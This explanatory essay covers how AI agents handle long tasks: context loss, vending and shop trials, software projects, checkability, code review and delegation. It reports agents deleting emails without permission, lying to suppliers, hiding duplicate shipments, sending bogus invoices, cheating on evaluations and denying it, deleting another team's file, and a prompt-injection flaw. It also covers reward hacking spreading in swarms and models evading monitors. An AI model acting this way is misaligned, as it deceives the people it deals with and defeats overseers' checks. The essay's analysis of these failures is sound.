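| Summarise | A short account of the work so far | The summary omits something that matters later |
| Write files | Whatever the agent opens | The agent never opens the right file |
| Retrieve notes | Notes that resemble a search | The agent doesn't search |
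| Hand over to a fresh copy | Instructions and files, but no history | Nobody wrote down what the last copy had learned |

Retrieval usually works by converting each note into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that notes about similar things get similar lists. When the agent searches, the software ranks the notes by their cosine similarity to the search:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

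Here *a* is the embedding of the search and *b* the embedding of a note. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A search for "gloves" will probably find a note about an earlier glove order. But if the order has dropped out of the agent's context, the agent may see no reason to search.

Something like this seems to have happened at a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs opened in April 2026. The start-up tests agents by having them run businesses. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent in charge ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent lost track of old orders once they left its context window.

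Models have become very good at finding information in their context window. Willison reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on an OpenAI test of long-context recall that used between half a million and a million tokens of text. This ability doesn't help a model recall an order that is no longer in the window.

### How a summary loses an instruction

Suppose a museum has an agent move its membership records to a new system, which takes three weeks.

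1. On the first day, the manager tells the agent not to email any members until the privacy officer has approved the new list.
2. The agent spends three days copying tables and fixing faults. Its context window fills up, and the scaffold has the model condense 200,000 tokens into 2,000.
3. The summary lists the finished tables and the remaining faults. It shortens the manager's instruction to "privacy officer to review list", because nobody has needed to email members yet.
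4. A week later, the model writes a second summary from the first. The review is now one of dozens of open items, and the summary leaves it out.
5. On day 20, the agent reaches the last item in its plan, "announce new system to members". Nothing in its context forbids this, so it sends 40,000 emails.

Both summaries were reasonable accounts of the work so far. But a good summary also has to include what will matter later, and a prohibition may seem irrelevant until the agent is about to break it. The risk of losing an instruction also compounds with each summary. An instruction with a 95% chance of surviving each summary has only about a 36% chance of surviving 20.

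In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an open-source agent, OpenClaw, had begun deleting her emails without permission. She had told it to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until she agreed, which worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the scaffold condensed the agent's history, and the condensed version omitted her instruction.

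A scaffold can prevent this by copying standing instructions, word for word, into every new context. This would have worked in the museum's case if someone had marked the manager's remark as a standing instruction when she made it. But people give many such instructions in passing, and a file of them all would soon be long and contradictory.

An agent's notes can also preserve bad decisions. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7 received some shipments twice, hid this from its suppliers, and wrote the practice into its notes as a policy.

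### A simulated year of selling snacks

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The main agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and send a second agent, which stood in for a human helper, to restock the machine. The main agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could store notes and search them. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs took five to ten hours.

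Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. A person who read the delivery emails carefully would have avoided many of the collapses. Agents assumed that an order had arrived on the morning it was due, when it would come later that day, and then treated the failed restocking as a crisis. In its worst run, Sonnet declared the business closed, and when it kept being charged the $2 fee, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI.

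Backlund and Petersson checked whether these collapses happened because the model's context window had filled. Sonnet stopped selling on day 102 on average, 51 days after its window filled, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped on day 8, long before its own was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, though with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75. The dates rule out the idea that agents collapse at the moment the window fills. Forgetting may still have done harm, because once the window was full, every new message pushed out an older one. In a separate test, though, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window.

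Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and is harder than the original Vending-Bench because suppliers may cheat the agent or go bankrupt, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate throughout the run, with no sign of the decline that affected every model in 2025. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November with a final balance of $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515.

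Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Nobody has earned that much in the simulation, so this is a rough target, but against it the best models seem to stay coherent for the year and still run the business fairly badly. The more successful models mostly negotiate harder or find cheaper suppliers.

Some agents also lie. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged these lower amounts. Andon Labs tells the models that it will judge them solely on their final bank balance, so Opus was still pursuing its goal, not drifting from it, but it did so in a way that an honest manager wouldn't.

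A newer model doesn't always score higher. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It identified the test, reproduced details from the original paper, and treated bankrupt suppliers and unhappy customers as possible traps. 新智元 reports that it placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of its poor result. Still, a model that identifies a simulation may behave differently in a real shop.

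*AutoVend* (2026) lists simulated supermarkets and online stores that other researchers have built. It points out that a final balance shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so some of these tests also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment it named Project Vend. Anthropic gave Claudius tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window. The Decoder recounts that Claudius lost money, had an identity crisis, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost. Andon Labs, which supplied the goods, had similar results elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

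The second phase went much better. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic added reminders, a way to take payment before ordering, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Staff also made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, and the shop rarely had a losing week.

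The new manager probably did little to make the shop profitable. Anthropic found that it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night. The models, tools and procedures all changed at around the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the results which change made the shop profitable.

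The customers in Anthropic's offices were also fairly friendly. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal who tested a similar machine talked it into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that an Andon Labs shop had no customers and was losing money fast. By mid-May, the Stockholm café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup. Its agent did arrange electricity, hire staff and get a permit for outdoor seating.

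Andon Labs ran a broader trial at the end of November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and ran five real businesses, with $1,000 for each and no human help allowed. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing and spent very little on advertising. It applied a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away customers.

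Fable made 11 of the 12 sales in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, but it spent heavily to get some of them. Its funeral-programme business took $338 from two orders and lost $503, the largest loss of the 15 businesses. Fable was therefore far more enterprising with real customers than its cautious year in the simulation suggested, although five businesses are a small sample.

An earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went worse. Seven agents had 72 hours, $300 each and an instruction to make as much money as possible, but none of them made any. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Most of the agents chose to wait for most of the time, and one paused for more than 40 hours. A long running time can therefore include very little work. Bottleneck Labs had earlier given GPT-5.6 Sol an existing phone app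 to promote for 24 hours. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the model made some legitimate improvements to the code and gained five users, but no revenue.

Few people could start a company and make a profit in three days either. These trials are better evidence of how agents behave with money and no supervision than of whether they could build a business over a year. Project Vend lasted for months and became profitable, but people designed the shop's procedures and handled the goods.

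The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage opened to the public in April 2025, gives agents a wider range of goals. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. In the first month, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity, with suggestions from people watching online. A later group organised a gathering in a San Francisco park that about 23 people attended, but the agents also wasted hours on a contact list that didn't exist. When one agent makes something up, the others can record it in their notes as fact, and its source is then lost.

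### Software that took agents weeks

Agents have done much better on some large software projects. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system.

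No agent had to remember the whole project. A simple program started a new session whenever an agent finished one, and each new copy read the progress notes before choosing a task. To claim a task, an agent added a small file to the shared project. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. Each copy could see from tests what worked and what didn't, even if the previous copy had described it incorrectly.

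Carlini left the coding to the agents, but he kept improving the tests and shortened the tests' output so that it wouldn't fill the context window. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He then had an established compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent found bugs in different files. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and the finished compiler still produced slow code.

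Cursor, which makes programming tools, reported in January 2026 that hundreds of agents had worked on a web browser for about a week and written more than a million lines of code. At first it gave all the agents equal roles. They avoided difficult tasks and held on to shared files for too long, so that 20 agents progressed at the speed of two or three. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out the plans, while a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. It also began each cycle with fresh copies of the agents, because those that ran for too long tended to drift. The line count doesn't measure quality, and outside programmers at first had trouble building the published code.

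The agents in both projects had an advantage over the one in the café, because almost everything that matters about a program is in its files. A new copy of the agent can read those files and run the tests. A café's files include the fact that the regulars dislike the new bread only if somebody has written it down.

This makes it hard to say how much of an agent's ability to work for long periods comes from the model. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem, and note that the same model can complete longer tasks with a better scaffold. Writing the compiler also required a capable model, since Carlini found that earlier versions of Claude couldn't produce a compiler that could build large projects.

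### Keeping notes and learning

An agent that writes down "the bakery closes at noon on Fridays" can use the fact next week if it reads the note. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business but never retrieved one. Even reading a thousand notes doesn't give an agent the judgement of someone who has managed a café for a year, because much of that judgement is hard to put into words, such as a sense of how much bread to order for a rainy Tuesday.

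Learning in the stronger sense changes the model's weights, so it acts differently without looking anything up. Some researchers think agents lag behind employees mainly because they don't learn this way on the job. Developers know how to change weights, but training on a narrow set of new examples also alters weights that older skills depend on. A model trained on a month of café orders might get better at ordering bread and worse at writing contracts. Researchers call this loss of older skills **catastrophic forgetting**.

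In 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT and ETH Zurich made some progress on this by using one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees an example of how to do the task. The student attempts the task, and training moves its choices towards those the teacher would make. Because the student learns from its own attempts, its weights change less than if it copied somebody else's text, and it forgets less of what it could do before.

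Another method, TTT-Discover, from researchers at Stanford, Nvidia and elsewhere, keeps training a model while it works on a single hard problem. The model proposes solutions, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights before the next attempts. TTT-Discover improved on the solutions earlier methods had found to several problems in mathematics and programming. But it needed a score for every attempt, and the training was meant to produce one excellent answer rather than a model that would be more useful for later work.

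In March 2026, Cursor described how it updates its coding model while people are using it. It turns users' reactions into rewards, trains on them, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Because the model learns from all users at once, it can learn that programmers dislike a certain kind of edit, but it won't necessarily learn how one company names its files. That might require a separate set of weights for each customer, trained on far fewer examples.

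A model that learns on the job is also harder to test. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that such systems need rules for safe updates and for when to delete sensitive data. A manager can open a file of notes and delete a bad one, such as Grok's policy on duplicate shipments. If the model had learned the same habit in its weights, the manager would have no line to delete, and tests from before the update wouldn't have caught it.

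## Why does it matter whether the work can be checked?

The 16 agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler made plenty of mistakes, but tests exposed many of them within minutes. The agent in the Stockholm café had no test that would show 3,000 gloves were too many. An unreliable agent can still be useful if sorting its good work from its bad takes much less effort than redoing the work. Otherwise its owner has to trust it, redo the work, or wait and see what happens.

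### What checking costs

In a finished Sudoku, each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9. Checking those 27 groups takes a couple of minutes, while solving a hard puzzle may take an hour. Checking the total of a column of 500 figures takes about as long as working it out, because the surest way to check is to add the figures again.

How long checking takes can also depend on the answer. Suppose a lawyer asks an agent whether any of 300 contracts lets a supplier raise its prices. If the agent points to such a clause, the lawyer can read it in a minute. If the agent reports none, the lawyer would have to read all 300 contracts to be sure. Reading a random 30 would be faster, but if five contracts contained the clause, the sample would miss all five about 59% of the time.

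The only real check on some decisions is to wait for the outcome. A drug company that develops one of three promising compounds may need ten years of trials to find out whether it works. Experienced scientists can assess the choice much sooner, but their assessment is only a prediction.

| Work | Time to do it | How to check it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | An hour | Look for repeated digits | Two minutes |
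| Formal proof | Weeks or months | Run a proof checker and read the statement | Minutes to hours |
| Total of 500 figures | 20 minutes | Add them again | 20 minutes |
| Research direction | A month | Wait for the results | Years |

These times are only rough, but they show why a low success rate matters less for some work than for other work. If an agent solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

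1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being correct, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, and 44 give 99%. If a program can pick out a correct answer, the agent's owner has a nearly dependable system, though the repeated attempts add to its running costs. Without a check, the owner has 44 answers and no way to tell which to use. Real agents gain less from repetition because they fail some tasks every time. Developers can also use checks that are easy to run as rewards in training.

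### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which gives a success rate of about one in eleven. That rate would be unacceptable in bookkeeping, but in mathematics the failures do little harm if someone can identify the successes.

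Part of that job can go to a **proof checker**. According to the Xena Project's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to follow. The writer states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Lean reports any gaps. The kernel applies the same rules regardless of the proof's length or whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

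Retraction Watch (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. A tired reader can easily miss such an error late in a long argument, but a proof checker will reject any step that depends on it.

The checker guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The claim that two different numbers *a* and *b* can satisfy *a* − *b* = 0 is false in ordinary arithmetic, but if someone carelessly writes it using Lean's natural numbers, the checker will accept 3 and 5 as proof. Similar mistakes can go unnoticed in a definition that the theorem uses.

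Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. If the theorem is about whole numbers, the statement may take only a few lines, and a specialist can quickly confirm that it says what was intended. But a theorem about objects that the paper itself introduces may depend on pages of new definitions, and an error in any of them could change what the theorem says. Someone also has to judge whether the result is interesting, since a proof-checking kernel can't do that.

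Proofs in ordinary prose take experts much longer to check. OpenAI had earlier published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. Experts had found an error in another that the company had been confident about, and were still studying several more. Experts can manage ten proofs, but roughly 400 of the October manuscripts came without proof code. If each took a specialist a week to read, one person would need nearly eight years to read them all.

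### Work that only people can judge

No program could check the evaluation designs in METR's November 2026 update the way Lean checks proofs. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if METR's bar is a minimum standard that a design can meet without being useful. In that case, models have improved considerably at work that no program can score, though they haven't yet produced a design that METR would use.

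Even the people who design evaluations find them hard to judge, because many flaws appear only once models have attempted the tasks. When METR expanded its test in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or the tasks were easy to reward-hack. A researcher who reads an AI-written design might miss the same kinds of flaw, so their initial approval would not show that the design was good.

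In another of the November tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. It is hard to decide what the right score is for such an argument. A program can measure how closely a model's scores match those of a panel of philosophers, but the panel may be wrong, and the model would then lose marks for a correct score.

A model can also choose a poor goal and then reach it. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Even extensive checking can miss such mistakes. For example, if customers complain about a website's slowest pages and an engineer reduces the average loading time instead, every measurement in the engineer's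 report may still be accurate.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, thinks people overstate how much verifiability matters. He argues that it is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer, and that skills carry over from easier-to-check tasks. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check work, though he says research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

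The change in METR's ratings supports him on the direction of progress. It is weaker evidence about the speed, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. AISI has suggested looking for officially judged wins in competitions that no program can grade, such as essay prizes. Such wins would be informative, although judges can't assess a five-year research programme in an afternoon, as they usually can an essay.

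### Passing the check without doing the work

Most checks are weaker than a proof checker but stronger than a first impression. A software test, for example, runs a program on some chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. SWE-bench Verified uses such tests to score agents on repairs to real open-source projects. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 finding that maintainers of those projects would have rejected about half of the test-passing repairs written by recent agents.

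A check that sometimes accepts wrong answers becomes less trustworthy as the work gets harder. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones. If the agent is right with probability *p*, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

| Agent's success rate (*p*) | Correct answers among those accepted (*f* = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
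| 1% | 17% |

If an agent is right once in a hundred attempts and the check is unreliable, most of the answers that pass will be wrong. Letting the agent retry until an answer passes doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

The formula also assumes that wrong answers pass by luck. Reinforcement learning undermines this assumption because it strengthens whatever earned the score, including tricks. If a coding agent must make a program run faster and can edit the file that times it, changing the timer may be the easiest way to score well. Training that relies only on the timer would reward this trick, known as reward hacking, as much as a faster program.

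In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The models cheated by searching the internet for existing solutions, attacking systems outside the task, or probing the test software for leaked answers. *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026) reports that attempts at cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one case, a configuration fault had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying. It wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert but did no harm.

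Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked. Because automatic scores were not enough and the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case either, the institute's staff inspect runs by hand before publishing results. The institute cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive.

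The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how much models differ. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives most of these figures from the start of December.

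| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating broadly. In one case it describes, an agent had to free some space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A program that measured only the free space would have recorded a success.

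The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so training on imperfect scores doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. A company can avoid much of it by choosing its model carefully. Even at the lowest rate, though, a company that ran 1,000 tasks a day would have about eight cases of cheating to find among them. The real rate could be higher or lower, depending on the opportunities to cheat that the tasks offer. The British tests used different models and much more adversarial tasks, so their rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's.

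Cheating can spread among agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating also carried over to new tasks.

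Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection. The rejected attempt still showed the other agents a way to cheat. If this holds outside the experiments, a company would need to both reject such attempts and keep them out of its agents' shared records. And 100 agents that rarely cheat when tested one at a time might cheat much more often as a team.

### More code than people can review

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a **pull request**, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the main version. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from five hours to 1.4, so the whole job goes 3.6 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the review would limit the gain to a factor of five.

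The limit is tighter if agents make the changes harder to review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their average request was 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%. If the one-hour review in the example took 91% longer, the tenfold gain in writing speed would make the whole job only 2.2 times faster.

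*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for 28 months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's technology chief gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached its target and was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

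Requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the order, automated reviewers covered more of the code than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat.

The flat figures are encouraging because they count against the fear that a large amount of AI code would quickly fill the company's products with faults. But they wouldn't reflect a design that becomes a nuisance in three years, and they don't show whether the automated reviewers were catching faults or whether there were few serious ones to catch. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works. If they approve it without reading it closely, the company may have nobody who understands it when it breaks.

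The company was also an unusually favourable case, since it put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools. The gain barely appeared in older projects. He and his colleagues therefore treat their results as nearer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Slow review, the time it takes to decide what to build, and users' limited interest in new software could each account for some of the difference. The result doesn't separate these causes, but it is a good reason not to treat lines of code or merged changes as finished work.

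### Can AI do the reviewing?

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that only 1% of the programmers surveyed had no experience of AI in code review, and that 79% used it to understand changes or guide their reviews. Between 39% and 46% had AI draft comments for them to check, while 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. When AI comments appeared on code they were reviewing, 89% checked whether the comments were valid.

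AI reviewers can find real problems, including cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to read GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating. Other work in METR's *Notes* found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models struggled to evade this sort of monitoring in 2025, but that small models could learn to evade larger monitors. A developer who used a monitor's verdict as a training reward would risk teaching the agent to evade the monitor, because the agent could raise its score by hiding its cheating.

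An AI reviewer may also share the author's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 changes, and each reviewer misses one error in five at random. On average, two errors remain after the first review and 0.4 after a second. But if half of the 10 errors come from a misunderstanding that the author and every reviewer share, no reviewer notices those five, and they remain after any number of reviews.

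| Number of AI reviews | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 5.04 |

The first review is still useful in the second case, but the third adds almost nothing. The real overlap between authors and reviewers could be much smaller or larger than half. We can't infer it from the flat reversal rate at He's company, because an error that neither the author nor the reviewer recognises may stay in the code for a long time. AI reviewers can also rate work too highly, as the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index did with GPT-5.5.

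A company can reduce the overlap by using a reviewer from a different developer, although many models learn from much the same text. It can also give the reviewer the customer's original request, so that the reviewer doesn't rely on the author's interpretation of it. Having the reviewer work out an answer before it sees the author's may also help, since in Cheng's experiments a wrong solution in the prompt made models' own attempts worse. Running the program helps too, because a crash can reveal an error that both models missed.

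Reviewers are most useful when they report something a person can confirm. One programmer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* would look at the line of code an AI comment referred to and reach their own conclusion. A comment that line 40 fails when a list is empty takes a minute to check. An approval with no comments, like the agent's report that none of the 300 contracts contains the clause, can only be confirmed by reading everything.

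## What does it take to hand a task over to a machine?

A school secretary who asks an agent to organise a class trip must say what she wants, tell the agent what the school already knows, give it a way to pay, monitor its work, and check the result. If the coach never arrives, the parents will complain to the school, not to the agent. Even an agent that is good at finding coaches can ruin the trip if someone handles any of these steps badly.

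| Part of delegation | For the school trip | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | A museum visit in May for 60 pupils, under £900 | The agent picks the cheapest museum, which has nothing to do with the course |
| Passing on context | Last year's coach firm was two hours late | It books the same firm |
| Granting access | The school's email and a card with a £900 limit | The card has no limit, and the agent pays £2,000 for a private tour |
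| Watching progress | A message before any payment the school can't get back | The secretary hears about the deposit a week later |
| Accepting the result | Comparing the bookings with the school calendar | The trip clashes with an exam |
| Answering for it | The school deals with the parents and the coach firm | Nobody knows who owes the parents a refund |

Software can help with most of this. Qi and colleagues list several measures: written goals with limits and budgets, permissions that cover only what the task needs, channels for alerts, approvals and takeovers, and logs of everything the agent did. A log can show how the school lost its deposit, but the agent has no money of its own to repay it, so a person or an organisation still has to answer for the result.

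Giving an agent access is risky because a stranger may be able to use that access too. In a **prompt injection**, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a specially written email could expose private data without the user clicking on anything. Copilot's developers patched that flaw, but the trip agent reads the school's email and holds the school's card, so anyone who can write to the school can try to give the agent orders.

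### When is delegation worth the trouble?

Delegating a task can take more effort than doing it. A simple test, with every cost in hours of a person's time, is to delegate if

specifying + checking + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × redoing + (1 − *d*) × harm] < doing

Here *p* is the agent's success rate and *d* is the share of its failures that the check catches. Someone has to redo the work when the check catches a failure, and when it misses one, the resulting harm is converted into hours.

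Suppose a report takes a person four hours to write. Specifying it for an agent takes half an hour, checking it takes one hour, and redoing it takes four. A bad report that passes the check takes 20 hours of apologies and repairs. If the check catches 90% of failures, the average failure adds 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20, or 5.6 hours. Specifying and checking take 1.5 hours, so delegation saves time only if failures add less than 2.5 hours per report on average. That requires a failure rate below 2.5/5.6, or about 45%, so the agent must succeed more than about 55% of the time.

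These numbers are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on the harm.

| Harm from a missed failure | Success rate above which delegation pays |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 38% |
| 20 hours | 55% |
| 100 hours | 82% |
| 1,000 hours | 97.6% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.75% |

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten would save a lot of time if a failure does 20 hours of harm, but lose a lot if it does 1,000. In the second case, a two-hour check that caught 99% of failures would bring the average time for delegating down to 3.9 hours, slightly less than a person would take to do the work.

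Quick repairs help even more. If a caught failure takes only one hour to fix, the required success rate in the example falls from 55% to 14%. OpenAI's agents needed help with more than half of their two-to-four-hour assignments in October, which seems to put them below 55%, but correcting an agent with one sentence takes far less time than redoing four hours of work. This may be why people delegate so much to agents that often can't finish alone.

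By the same arithmetic, if a failure does 20 hours of harm, checking reduces the average loss per failure to 5.6 hours, a saving of 14.4 hours. Each check takes an hour, so checking is worthwhile only while the agent fails more than about 7% of the time. A manager who looked only at averages would stop reading the reports once the agent got better than that. But averages are a poor guide if a single failure could bankrupt the business.

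The test leaves out the price of running the agent. It also assumes that a person doing the work makes no mistakes, which favours doing it by hand. The manager has to guess *p* and *d*, and will guess badly at first.

### How much authority do people give agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds before Claude finished or asked a question, or the user stepped in. But the longest turns were growing quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

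METR had estimated the 50% time horizon of the best Claude model of the time at about five hours. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The gap between 45 minutes and five hours is weak evidence for this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the first figure is how long the model ran and the second is how long the tasks would take a person. The steady rise in turn length is better evidence. Turn length didn't jump when a new model came out, so some of the increase probably came from users learning to trust the tool, or from improvements to the tool itself.

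Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They watched for trouble instead of approving each step.

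The reasons Claude or its users stop a task show which parts of delegation are hardest. When Claude stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to ask for a missing password or other access in 12%. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply technical context it lacked (32% of interruptions). A more capable model might choose well between two approaches, but it would still need someone to give it the password.

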